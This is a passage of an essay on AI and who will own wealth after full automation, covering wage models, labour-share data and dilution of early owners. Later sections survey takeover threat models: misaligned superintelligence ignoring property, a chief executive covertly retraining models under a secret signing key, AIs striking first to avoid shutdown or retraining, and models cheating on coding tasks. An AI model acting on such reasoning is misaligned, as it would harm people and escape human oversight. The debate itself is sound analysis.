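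He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy can't keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work or that work becomes ever more expensive. It can grow without more supplementary work. Restrepo shows that AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

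Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, more computing makes workers more productive. Afterwards, workers only add to what computing produces.

An employer has no reason to pay someone more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per worker and pays each worker $60,000, the cost of replacing them. If computing expands until output is $10 million per worker, the wage is still $60,000, and workers' share of output has fallen from 60% to 0.6%. People who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

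Restrepo argues that total wages won't fall because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy, they would leave that zone only if they earned at least as much outside it. But the argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, it has to compete for that land with the AI economy, and wages could fall. Restrepo answers that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, but workers who own no land could still earn less.

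There are also large differences between workers within the total. Automation comes gradually if computing is scarce, so people have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and each advance in AI takes over a task immediately, wages can fall suddenly, and they always fall when AI learns the last task that a group of workers could do.

Restrepo puts the world's total computing at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as all the world's computers. If machine computing doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains. If AI could do the same work with a thousandth of the computing a brain uses, catching up would take about ten years less. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that human work could remain a large part of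 the total for some years after AGI.

Restrepo and Albrecht disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Albrecht writes that labour would become worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. In Restrepo's formula, workers still earn a wage because employing them frees computing power for other uses. Their share of income goes to zero only if computing power keeps growing. Restrepo assumes this growth without asking whether investors would keep paying for it, and Albrecht doubts they would.

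Restrepo and Imas disagree about whether enough computing can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and he asks whether the patient would really insist on a human. Many wouldn't, but if some people want a human whatever the alternative, no amount of computing can replace that worker, and Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies to that kind of work.

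### What the labour share shows so far

The American labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1%, while pay per hour rose only 1.0% after inflation. The labour share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

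Most of the fall in labor's share of income came before AI could have caused it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the long decline to the early 2000s. They found that the share had fallen another 1.6 percentage points since before the pandemic, but that its path resembled those after earlier recessions. This latest fall occurred within industries, as in the previous two downturns, and they saw little evidence of anything new.

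Part of the recent decline in the labour share may come from how the government measures output. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, with $55 going to workers and $45 to owners. If a new tariff adds $5 to the price and the government collects it, the official labour share drops from 55% to 52.4%, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. The economist Joel Prakken excluded such taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He found that the labour share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. This is notable because he expects AI agents to lower the labour share and was looking for signs of it.

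Official figures for the labour share also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, then revised its data back to 2021 and named the third quarter's 53.0% as the record low. So a change of a few tenths of a point means very little. In Patel's interview, Imas cited work suggesting that the labour share has never fallen if the accounting rules are kept constant, though many economists accept that it has declined.

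Other evidence suggests the same. The economist Gregory Daco says that the recent gains in American productivity predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, September 2026). In November Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but he saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

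The data do not yet show AI moving income from workers to owners. But this is only weak evidence against Trammell and Patel, who expect a large shift only once machines can work without people. Until then, AI could make the remaining human tasks more valuable and even raise labour's share of income, just as more vans in a city would be good for drivers until the vans could drive themselves.

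## Whether the first owners keep their share of wealth

If machines eventually work without people, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. The people who own most capital at that point might keep their share of it, or newcomers might gradually replace them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sets out a simple version of Laine's forecast in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and earns the same return, so everyone's share of wealth stays the same. For shares to stay fixed, though, everyone must also save equally and newcomers must capture none of the growth. Millidge thinks newcomers will capture a great deal of it, while Trammell and Patel expect the biggest and thriftiest owners to hold a growing share of wealth.

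### How fast newcomers dilute the old owners

Beren Millidge argued that the original owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all of its growth. If even 1% of the new value goes to newcomers, the newcomers own part of the capital in the next round, when another 1% goes to newcomers, and so on. He guessed that established owners today capture less than half of new value, and he expected this to dilute them almost entirely within a few generations.

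He didn't work out how long it would take, and the following calculation is not his. Suppose the old owners hold all $100 of the world's capital and the economy doubles. If a fraction λ of the $100 gain leaks, they end up with 200 − 100λ dollars out of 200, which is a share of 1 − λ/2. If the same fraction of their gains leaks every time the economy doubles, then after n doublings

old owners' share = (1 − λ/2)^n

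and their wealth has grown by a factor of (2 − λ)^n.

| Leak | Doublings until their share halves | Share after 10 doublings | Growth of their wealth over 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 974-fold |
| 10% | 14 | 60% | 613-fold |
| 25% | 5 | 26% | 269-fold |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.6% | 58-fold |

Any leak eventually brings the share close to zero, as Millidge wrote, but a 1% leak takes far too long to matter. After 138 doublings, the economy would be more than 10^41 times its present size. If output grew only as fast as energy use, the economy would use all the energy from every star in the Milky Way after about 83 doublings, even if every star were as bright as the Sun. The old owners would still have about two thirds of all wealth by then. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on his guess that the leak is large.

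Whether the first owners keep their share also depends on how fast the economy grows. Ten doublings take more than 230 years at 3% a year, but only ten years if the economy doubles annually. Even if half of their gains in each doubling went to other people, the first owners would be 58 times as rich after ten doublings.

Millidge argues that owners of capital lose some of the gains from lending because they can't tell how much each borrower could pay. Suppose they offer the same loan to two AI-run firms, one of which can earn $25 with the money and the other $15, but they don't know which is which. If they charge $25, the weaker firm refuses and they collect $25. If they charge $15, both firms accept and they collect $30, but the better firm keeps $10, a quarter of what the two earn together. The owners lose this share even though they have a monopoly on capital. Millidge expects the loss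 to be largest when growth is fastest, because new industries are hard to understand.

### A century of shareholders

The history of American stocks gives a rough idea of how fast early owners' share shrinks. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that American companies' total profits kept pace with the economy, but earnings and dividends per share grew about 2% a year more slowly. The difference went to new shares, which start-ups and established companies kept issuing to raise money. By their estimate, for every share that existed in 1926, there were 5.49 in late 2001.

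The American economy grew about 3.45% a year from 1871, so it doubled roughly every 20 years. With a shortfall of 2% a year, existing shares lose about a third of their claim on the economy over 20 years. In the formula above, that is a leak of around two thirds, which is larger than Millidge needs.

Bernstein and Arnott found similar gaps abroad. Dividends per share grew 2.3% a year more slowly than the economy in seven countries that escaped serious war damage in the twentieth century, and 4.1% more slowly in nine that suffered such damage. They suggested that very fast technological change might hurt existing shareholders much as a war does, by making equipment worthless and forcing companies to raise money to replace it.

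These figures are for an owner who keeps the same shares and spends the dividends. An owner who reinvests the dividends can buy some of the new shares and does much better. American shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation over the twentieth century, dividends included, while the economy grew 3.3%. Relative to the size of the economy, the dividends on a fixed holding shrank to about 7% of their starting level, while a holding with all dividends reinvested and no taxes or fees would have grown 25-fold. Returns exceeded economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries; they equaled it in Japan and were slightly lower in Italy.

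So past owners lost much of their share of wealth through their own spending, not only to newcomers. Still, hardly anyone managed to reinvest everything for a century. Patel suggested in an interview that the Rockefellers' heirs don't own everything partly because index funds did not exist for most of that time. A few companies produced most of the growth, and families that didn't own them fell behind.

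### Unequal saving

Trammell and Patel start from how unequal ownership already is. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

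If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of it, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans hold a different mix from the rich, with about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini could plausibly reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

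Unequal saving would push it higher still. If two owners each start with $1 million and earn 30% a year, and one reinvests 90% of her income while the other reinvests 80% of his, her wealth grows 27% a year and his grows 24%. After 30 years she has about $1.3 billion and he has $635 million. At first he spends twice as much as she does, but by the thirtieth year she spends slightly more than he does because her fortune is twice as large. If they earned 5% a year instead, she would need about 145 years to become twice as rich as him at the same saving rates.

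In the past, the rich have tended to save more than the poor. In the interview, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers that it build more data centres. Under full automation, such savers could keep reinvesting without a shortage of workers lowering their returns.

### Companies that most people cannot buy

Large investors may also earn higher returns. Good advice costs about the same whether someone has $1 million or $1 billion to invest, so it takes a smaller share of a larger fortune. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment.

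The rich can also buy into companies that don't sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel think this is because more of a company's value now lies in things that outsiders can't easily judge. A haulage firm can let investors count its lorries, but a company that published its best algorithm to reassure small investors would be giving it away. Extreme inequality would lead more companies to stay private, since a company has little reason to go public if a few people have nearly all the money.

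In *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026) estimated how much this has mattered. They valued public companies' patents by how share prices moved when the patents were granted, and private companies' patents by characteristics such as citations. After subtracting research costs, they found that private companies produced 16.5% of the gains from innovation in 1979 and 38.9% in 2015. They then simulated an economy in which only the richest 1% could invest in private innovation. That group's share of wealth rose by nearly 9 percentage points, compared with almost 13 in reality. In a simulation where everyone earned the same return, it rose by less than one point.

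Other versions of the simulation still explained at least half of the actual increase. But they all assume that only rich people can invest in private firms, when in fact other people own parts of these firms through public companies and pension funds, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

In Patel's June 2026 interview, Trammell was fairly optimistic that ordinary savers would keep getting access. He said that private companies made up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, excluding the smallest, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Events have mostly matched his expectations. That month SpaceX sold shares to the public in a record $75 billion deal (Dina 2026, *SpaceX IPO*). It had already absorbed xAI, which Trammell and Patel had used as an example of a company that ordinary savers couldn't buy. OpenAI had filed confidentially to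 go public, and Anthropic planned to list on 19 November.

The public is buying in late, though, because companies can now raise so much money privately that they often wait longer and grow larger before they list (Marketplace, *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?*, 2026). Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed to go public, according to Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026). Savers who buy at that price can share in any later growth, but founders, employees and earlier investors have already gained the first trillion dollars or so.

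Wealth can become more concentrated while the old rich lose their place. Zheng (2021) notes that about a tenth of the people on the Forbes 400, a magazine's list of the richest Americans, drop off each year, and that only 20% of the people on the 1982 list had family on it in 2018. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, found that people moving into and out of the top group accounted for half of the recent rise in inequality at the top. Gârleanu and Panageas (2024), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, model unequal returns and turnover among the rich together. In their model, young firms displace old ones, and the gains are split very unevenly among the young innovators. Millidge could therefore be right about who loses, and Trammell and Patel could also be right about how unequal the result is.

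### The Kelly rule

Wealth also depends on how much risk people take. Someone who takes no risks grows poor relative to bolder investors, and someone who takes too many eventually loses nearly everything. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the fraction of wealth to stake is

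f* = p − (1 − p)/b

The rule comes from choosing the stake f that maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, which is p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). The logarithm is useful because gains and losses multiply, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

If a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. Take an investor who starts with $100, makes 100 of these bets and wins 60. She ends up with about $749 if she stakes 20% of her wealth each time, $240 if she stakes 5%, and about $3 if she stakes 50%. The odds favoured her on every bet, but at a 50% stake a win multiplies her money by only 1.5, while a loss halves it.

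Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, the probability that those people own 99% of the world approaches 1 over time. The same is true of any other fraction short of all of it. Luck matters less as the number of bets grows, so the people with the fastest average growth almost certainly overtake everyone else.

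This doesn't make the rule right for everybody, because people with different goals should accept different amounts of risk. Trammell and Patel tell readers who want a large share of the future to take unusual risks while they are not yet rich, adding that "you will probably go bust". They advise the few who succeed to switch to the Kelly rule and save almost everything. The result also describes the very long run, so a few reckless investors could stay lucky for decades.

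### Heirs, trusts and foundations

Families have rarely had the discipline this requires. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, studied turnover in the Forbes 400 and concluded that heirs typically halve their inherited wealth every 20 years or less relative to output per person, a decline of about 3.4% a year. They blamed spending, charitable gifts, taxes, bad investments and the division of estates among several heirs. The list may exaggerate the decline, because families tend to appear on it when they have been unusually lucky, but the old American dynasties have clearly not taken over the economy.

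AI could remove several of these causes. A good AI adviser would prevent most foolish investments, and people who lived indefinitely would have no estates to divide. If people still die and leave their money to their children, division among heirs will remain a powerful cause. In Alexander's example, a tycoon has four children who each have four of their own, so every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He thinks division matters less when returns are high. That is true of how much each heir can buy, but high returns don't protect an heir's share of total wealth if everyone else earns them too. In the example of the two savers, the woman who reinvests 90% ends up twice as rich as the man who reinvests 80%. If she has four heirs and he has one, each of hers gets about half as much as his.

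Alexander doubts that this will prevent great inequality, because some rich people will split their fortunes thousands of ways while others won't split theirs at all. He also expects a gap between generations. If everyone received a universal basic income of $50,000 and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who saved half would have $25 million at the start of the second. People born centuries later could never catch up with those who had been saving since the beginning.

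If there were no wages, an heir who wasted his inheritance could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect worried parents to respond by putting more of their money in trusts, which can keep descendants from spending it quickly. AI might make such commitments easier to keep.

Foundations could also grow much larger. American law requires them to spend about 5% of their assets each year, so they barely grow when returns are 5%. If they earned 30%, they could spend the 5% and still grow 25% a year, slightly faster than the man who reinvests 80% of his income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a growing share of the world's income would go to foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly.

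### Countries that start with little capital

For the past 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who could produce much more once given modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop under full automation, because a robot would produce as much in a rich country as in a poor one. Suppose people in one country own $200,000 of capital each and people in another own $10,000. If both groups earn the same return and reinvest the same share of it, the first will stay 20 times as rich as the second, however fast their wealth grows.

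A country with plenty of oil or minerals might do better, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But natural resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A poor country could still become comfortable without catching up. In Patel's interview, Trammell pointed out that small savings could soon pay for a lot of consumption if returns were very high. At 30% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $262,000 in 30 years. He would prioritise buying shares over retraining workers, either through a national investment fund or by subsidising citizens' own purchases, though he would do some of both.

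This only works if the country buys the right shares. In the same interview, Imas compared electricity with social media. Electricity companies collect little of the value electricity creates, because most of it goes to the people and businesses that use it, while social media companies keep much of the value they create. If AI turns out like electricity, Nigeria could buy a broad index of the world's companies. If a few AI laboratories keep most of the gains, it needs shares in those laboratories, which are harder to get. Imas thought freely available AI models might prevent laboratories from keeping most of the gains, since a laboratory only six or nine months ahead of them can't charge much for long.

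### Who gets the founder's stake

The same uncertainty applies to the leak. Laine thought investors might eventually do without human founders, and Trammell and Patel expect the entrepreneurs to be AI systems that people own and pass down. In the lending example, the better firm kept $10 that the owners of capital failed to collect. If those owners also own the firm and the AI that runs it, they get the $10 anyway.

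So past turnover among the rich is a poor guide to the size of the leak after full automation. If people own all the AI founders, the leak depends on how early other investors can buy into the founders' companies. A large leak could still shift wealth from everyone else to the few people who own the best systems, but humans as a group would lose nothing.

Humans as a group would hold a smaller share of wealth if AI systems could own property. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi argues that AIs would then end up controlling all the capital, because AIs instructed to seek the best returns would get them. He also thinks banning AI ownership would cause trouble, since AIs that own nothing would find it hard to operate and trade. That seems a smaller problem, because an AI can trade on behalf of a company that owns the assets.

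His main argument is strong even if the AIs start with very little. Suppose they own 1% of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, while people reinvest 80%. If both earn 30% a year, the AIs will own half of all capital after about 97 years, even if no more capital passes to them from people. If people reinvest only half of their income, it takes about 38 years. But if the law assigns everything an AI earns to a human owner, and courts can enforce this, the AIs' reinvestment only makes their owners richer.

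Millidge saw little commercial reason to build AIs that work for themselves. He expected them to come from mistakes, from people who wanted to do harm, or from companies gradually giving their systems more freedom. Zvi found it funny that Trammell and Patel expected charitable trusts to accumulate capital but didn't consider that AIs might. A ban on AI ownership would also have to deal with foundations, because one with AI managers, a dead founder and a duty to spend slowly would behave much like an AI that owned itself, even if the AI legally owned nothing.

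## Whether property rights survive superintelligence

Property rights, including any law that gives a human owner everything an AI earns, are useful only if somebody enforces them. A share in a company is an entry in a database. If the company withholds a shareholder's dividends, she can sue, a judge can order it to pay, and officials can take the money from its bank account. She relies on people who can use force on behalf of a state that is stronger than any company. If AI systems became stronger than the state, or took over the work of its police and army, she would own only what those systems let her keep.

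Most forecasts of who will own the galaxies assume that property rights will be enforced. Zvi lists the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that everyone will respect private property forever and at any scale, and that people will invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs. He agrees that inequality would grow without limit under those assumptions, but he thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to last into an age of superintelligence. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, as saying that a legal title would mean as much to a superintelligence as a card with "I OWN YOU" written in crayon would mean to the sea.

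### The argument from force

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property lasts only while its owner, or someone on the owner's side, is strong enough to defend it. The Aztecs were rich in gold but weaker than the Spanish, who took it. Similarly, if a chief executive had aligned a superintelligence with his own aims, the company's board could legally dismiss him but could not make him leave. A superintelligence that served nobody would have even less reason to respect property rights, since it could use the universe for its own aims instead of handing it to people who might one day replace it with a newer system.

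Conquerors have usually left the people they conquered some of their property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points out that even the Mongols and the conquistadors did this, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But those conquerors needed local people to grow food and pay taxes, and a superintelligence with enough robots wouldn't need them.

Animals also respect each other's possessions without any police. One reader of the essay noted that tracking collars show wolf packs stopping at the edges of their neighbours' territories, and cited the biologist John Maynard Smith, who explained such behaviour with a simple game. Suppose two animals want the same food, worth 10 points. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the 10 or losing 30 to injury, so each loses 10 on average. If they follow the rule that whoever arrived first keeps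 the food, each gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. An animal that always fights averages only 0 against followers of this rule, because it gets 10 when it arrives first but loses 10 on average when it arrives second.

Respect for property can therefore arise from the danger of fighting, but only if both sides are in danger. An intruder that wins 99% of its fights gains an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6 points per fight, so it has no reason to leave the owner alone. A superintelligence facing human owners would probably be in the same position.

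Even a superintelligence that wanted the best for everyone might not preserve the existing distribution of wealth. If Anna has a thousand times as much as Ben because she bought the right shares in 2020, an AI that cares equally about both has no obvious reason to preserve the difference. It might hesitate to break promises that people had built their lives around. But it might be able to give Ben a good life and let Anna carry out most of her plans without protecting her whole fortune. The essay adds that people who raced to build the AI in the hope of owning galaxies could end up with nothing.

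### An AI that follows its company's rules

Replying in the discussion below the essay, Alexander agreed that property might well not survive, but he thought it could survive without anyone deciding to preserve it. AI companies write specifications that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Alexander expected companies to keep writing specifications that require roughly what an employer asks of a good remote worker: serve users, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company, and defer to a board. He thought the government would probably join that board once it saw what was at stake.

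He didn't think there would be much time to change this approach after AI could work like a good employee and before it became superintelligent. Officials would then ask their superintelligences how to get through the transition safely and follow the advice. The rich would want to keep the existing order, and a revolution would be as hard to organise as usual. Money could stay valuable simply because nobody had replaced it. A shareholder's claim would also be much safer than it is today, because the strongest power in the world would obey the courts that recognised that claim.

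The essay's author objected that companies had written their specifications for chatbots. These documents mostly cover which requests to refuse, with little about what a system should do if it could take over the world. A model can learn to give answers that fit the document in ordinary conversations without understanding it deeply, or understand it without wanting to follow it. Another reader pointed out that models already cheat on programming tasks, which no company wants. A third replied that this particular fault is known to come from training that rewarded cheating, and that different instructions during training greatly reduce it.

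Alexander answered that he had never called today's models fully aligned. If people survive, he argued, someone will have found a form of alignment that holds up in new situations, and obedience to a specification is as good a candidate as any. This is reasonable, but it only describes the worlds in which alignment works and gives a shareholder no reason to think those worlds are likely.

An AI that obeys the law may also not enforce it. The essay's author noted that OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative. A model could follow that rule, steal nothing, and still stand by while someone else took a shareholder's property. The police could use AI too, but then her ownership would depend on who gave the police's AI its orders.

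That person might be a chief executive who had taken control of the AI. Alexander thought this would be very hard to do. The chief executive would have to replace the alignment staff with people who were loyal and extremely competent, retrain every important model over several months, and hide all of this from colleagues, rivals and the government. Alexander compared it to a hospital head trying to get staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. His opponents replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key posts, and that a chief executive could take many small steps that each looked harmless. For example, a company could train its AI to obey the latest specification signed with the company's secret key, and whoever held the key could later sign a new one.

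It would be easier for the company as a whole to turn its AI against everybody else, because its staff would all gain and would not need to deceive one another. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that superintelligence inherently tends to concentrate power, since whoever can spend the most on computing has better thinking than anyone else. A small group with that advantage might gain control lawfully, without a coup.

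### What a shareholder keeps in four cases

How much a shareholder keeps depends mainly on what the AI is aligned with.

| What the AI follows | Who decides about property | What a shareholder probably keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Aims that nobody intended | The AI | Nothing, unless the AI gains by leaving people alone |
| The orders of a few people | Those people | Whatever they choose to grant her |
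| The law and its specification | Courts, governments and company boards | Her shares, minus taxes and dilution |
| Its own moral judgement | The AI | What it thinks right for her, perhaps the same as everyone else |

A misaligned AI might not take everything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes losing the power to build a decent life from losing influence over the direction of civilisation. He argues that the most radical losses would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and he thinks the case for expecting this is speculative. An AI with less power might leave people their houses and gardens. But its legal owners would no longer control it, so shares in the company that built it would be worth very little.

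If the AI obeys a few people, they might choose to respect shares. One reader imagined a company's board that controlled an obedient superintelligence and wanted a fair way to divide up space. Shareholdings would be an obvious formula, since the shareholders elected the board and the law already recognises their claims. A critic thought an equal split among the people needed for such a takeover would be more natural, because most of them would be engineers with very different shareholdings. The reader who proposed dividing space by shares gave that outcome only about a 1% or 2% chance.

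Alexander and one of his readers disagreed about a similar group in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop. In one ending, a committee of officials and business leaders controls the superintelligence. The reader thought this committee had displaced the shareholders, much as industrialists displaced aristocrats. Alexander replied that some members might be the company's largest shareholders, and that a group drawn from the existing system would probably keep money for the same reasons that system does. Keeping money would help the large shareholders on the committee more than a nurse whose pension fund owns a few shares.

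The case in which AI follows the law comes closest to what Trammell and Patel assume. The AI Futures Project describes something like it in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People can then trade claims on galaxies for assets on Earth, and the rich of 2040 end up with most of the galaxies, according to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique by a writer who would otherwise be grateful for such a future.

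Such claims would be hard to enforce at a distance, since a message from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a trader who keeps his side of a bargain for two million years while his partner cheats, and the news might take even longer to reach the cheat's other trading partners. It proposes putting a superintelligent monitor on every space probe to enforce property rights, an idea *AI 2040* also mentions in passing. This would work only if the monitors stayed loyal to the original legal order for millions of years with nobody close enough to correct them.

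Nobody knows how likely the four cases are. The reader who imagined the board gave a probability of more than 90% to outcomes in which the AI ignores property, because it is misaligned, obeys one person, or serves what people would want on reflection. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls a future in which oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless abundance. Anyone who expects a share in an AI company to entitle them to a galaxy is relying mostly on the law-following case, which requires people to solve alignment and then use it to preserve existing arrangements.

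### Giving AIs something to lose

In the misaligned case, human property could still survive if the AIs gained more from a shared legal order than from theft. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to bring this about. They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If a developer finds that its AI's aims differ somewhat from its own, it will want to shut the AI down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its aims, so the AI has reason to strike first, and people who know this have reason to strike even sooner.

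Suppose a war between people and AIs would destroy a fraction *d* of all resources, and the AIs would win with probability *p*. The AIs can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) of today's resources from fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20%, so each expects 40%. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. But if the AIs would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%, they expect 98% from fighting, so a peaceful division could leave people at most about 2%. People could still live comfortably on that share in a very rich world, but it would shrink towards zero as the AIs grew stronger.

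Salib and Goldstein expect trade to change this calculation. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs could not enforce a peace treaty, since nobody would be left to sue after a war, but they could make billions of small bargains. An AI might provide a cancer cure in exchange for computing time. If seizing human property would bring the AIs a one-off gain of 2% of all resources, while trading with people brought them 0.5% every year, trade would be worth more after four years.

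This works in the long run only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs are better at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do them because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because human labor doesn't use chips. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

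Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, defends AI property rights without assuming that anyone needs human labour. He expects AIs to leave idle human owners alone for fear that their own property would be taken next. He compares this to Alaska, whose total wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take it, but Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody else's property would then feel safe, and people would stop working and investing. In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode 48 (2026), he cited Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, industrial output fell by 80%, and the grain harvest fell by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse, but it must have made things worse.

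His interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that taking property from people who produce nothing would frighten anyone who still produced something. Assadi replied that every AI should expect a better model to replace it, and that an AI with savings for that day would not want a rule that takes property from those who stop producing. Filan then imagined AIs that could never become obsolete. They could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves there, so they would have a motive for conquest that the other American states don't have for conquering Alaska. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could go on strike or destroy their own computers. Both considered it an open question whether computers would stay so easy to destroy.

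*On Owning Galaxies* accepts that AIs might respect each other's property, as countries follow international law because war is more expensive. But it argues that people would no more be parties to the AIs' arrangements than dogs are to human contracts. Zvi likewise expects AIs eventually to expropriate people while still respecting one another's claims, as has often happened to groups that were rich but powerless. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after wealthy Jewish merchants and used the property it took to find more of them. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, as Assadi's argument predicts, but the Inquisition carried on because it collected the gains while the whole country bore the losses.

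Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs no partners, or if AIs become so good at coordinating that they need no property rules. He also thinks a sudden encounter between very unequal societies is dangerous, as it was for the Tasmanians, who lost everything to British settlers in the nineteenth century. His argument therefore depends on AI developing gradually and in many varieties. A common test of whether development will be gradual is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner and progress explodes. Assadi thinks there may be about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 recently. But he puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at only 5% to 10%, because it would have to happen without many new chips or much new data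 from outside.

Other critics think the rights would make matters worse. In the LessWrong discussion *ai rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author of the proposal replied that this depends on whether people remain better than AIs at producing something, or can at least produce it at a lower relative cost. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would let them keep property only if they didn't use it to become more dangerous to people. But rich AIs might be well placed to get those conditions changed.

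A supporter of the proposal argued on a forum for effective altruists that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would prefer honest trade while it was about as capable as a person, because theft might get it shut down and leave it unable to buy any. A critic answered that the same AI would also benefit from secretly starting a pandemic if that could double its wealth and it was unlikely to be caught. The critic added that peaceful bargaining can amount to extortion, with the terms getting worse as people get weaker. The worsening terms match the calculation above, in which people's share falls as *p* approaches 1.

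It is also unclear who would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Filan suspected that the proposal was really a way to pause AI development. Assadi answered that companies would have to train AIs that wanted to pay them back, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan pointed out that a company able to do this could presumably make the AI do whatever else the company wanted, so rights would add little safety. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift away from human aims even if the first were loyal, and that people would then be glad to have a legal order the AIs already depended on. Rights would therefore offer some protection if alignment failed gradually, but much less against a powerful AI that was misaligned from the start.

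### Losing property without force

An owner can lose everything even if every AI obeys the law. *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an AI far cleverer than people could get them to sign away their property in a contract that a court would uphold. Suppose someone offers a saver a new security in exchange for her shares, and the terms run to 40,000 pages. She can't judge them herself, so she asks her own AI adviser. The adviser protects her only if it is loyal and about as capable as the AI that drafted the contract.

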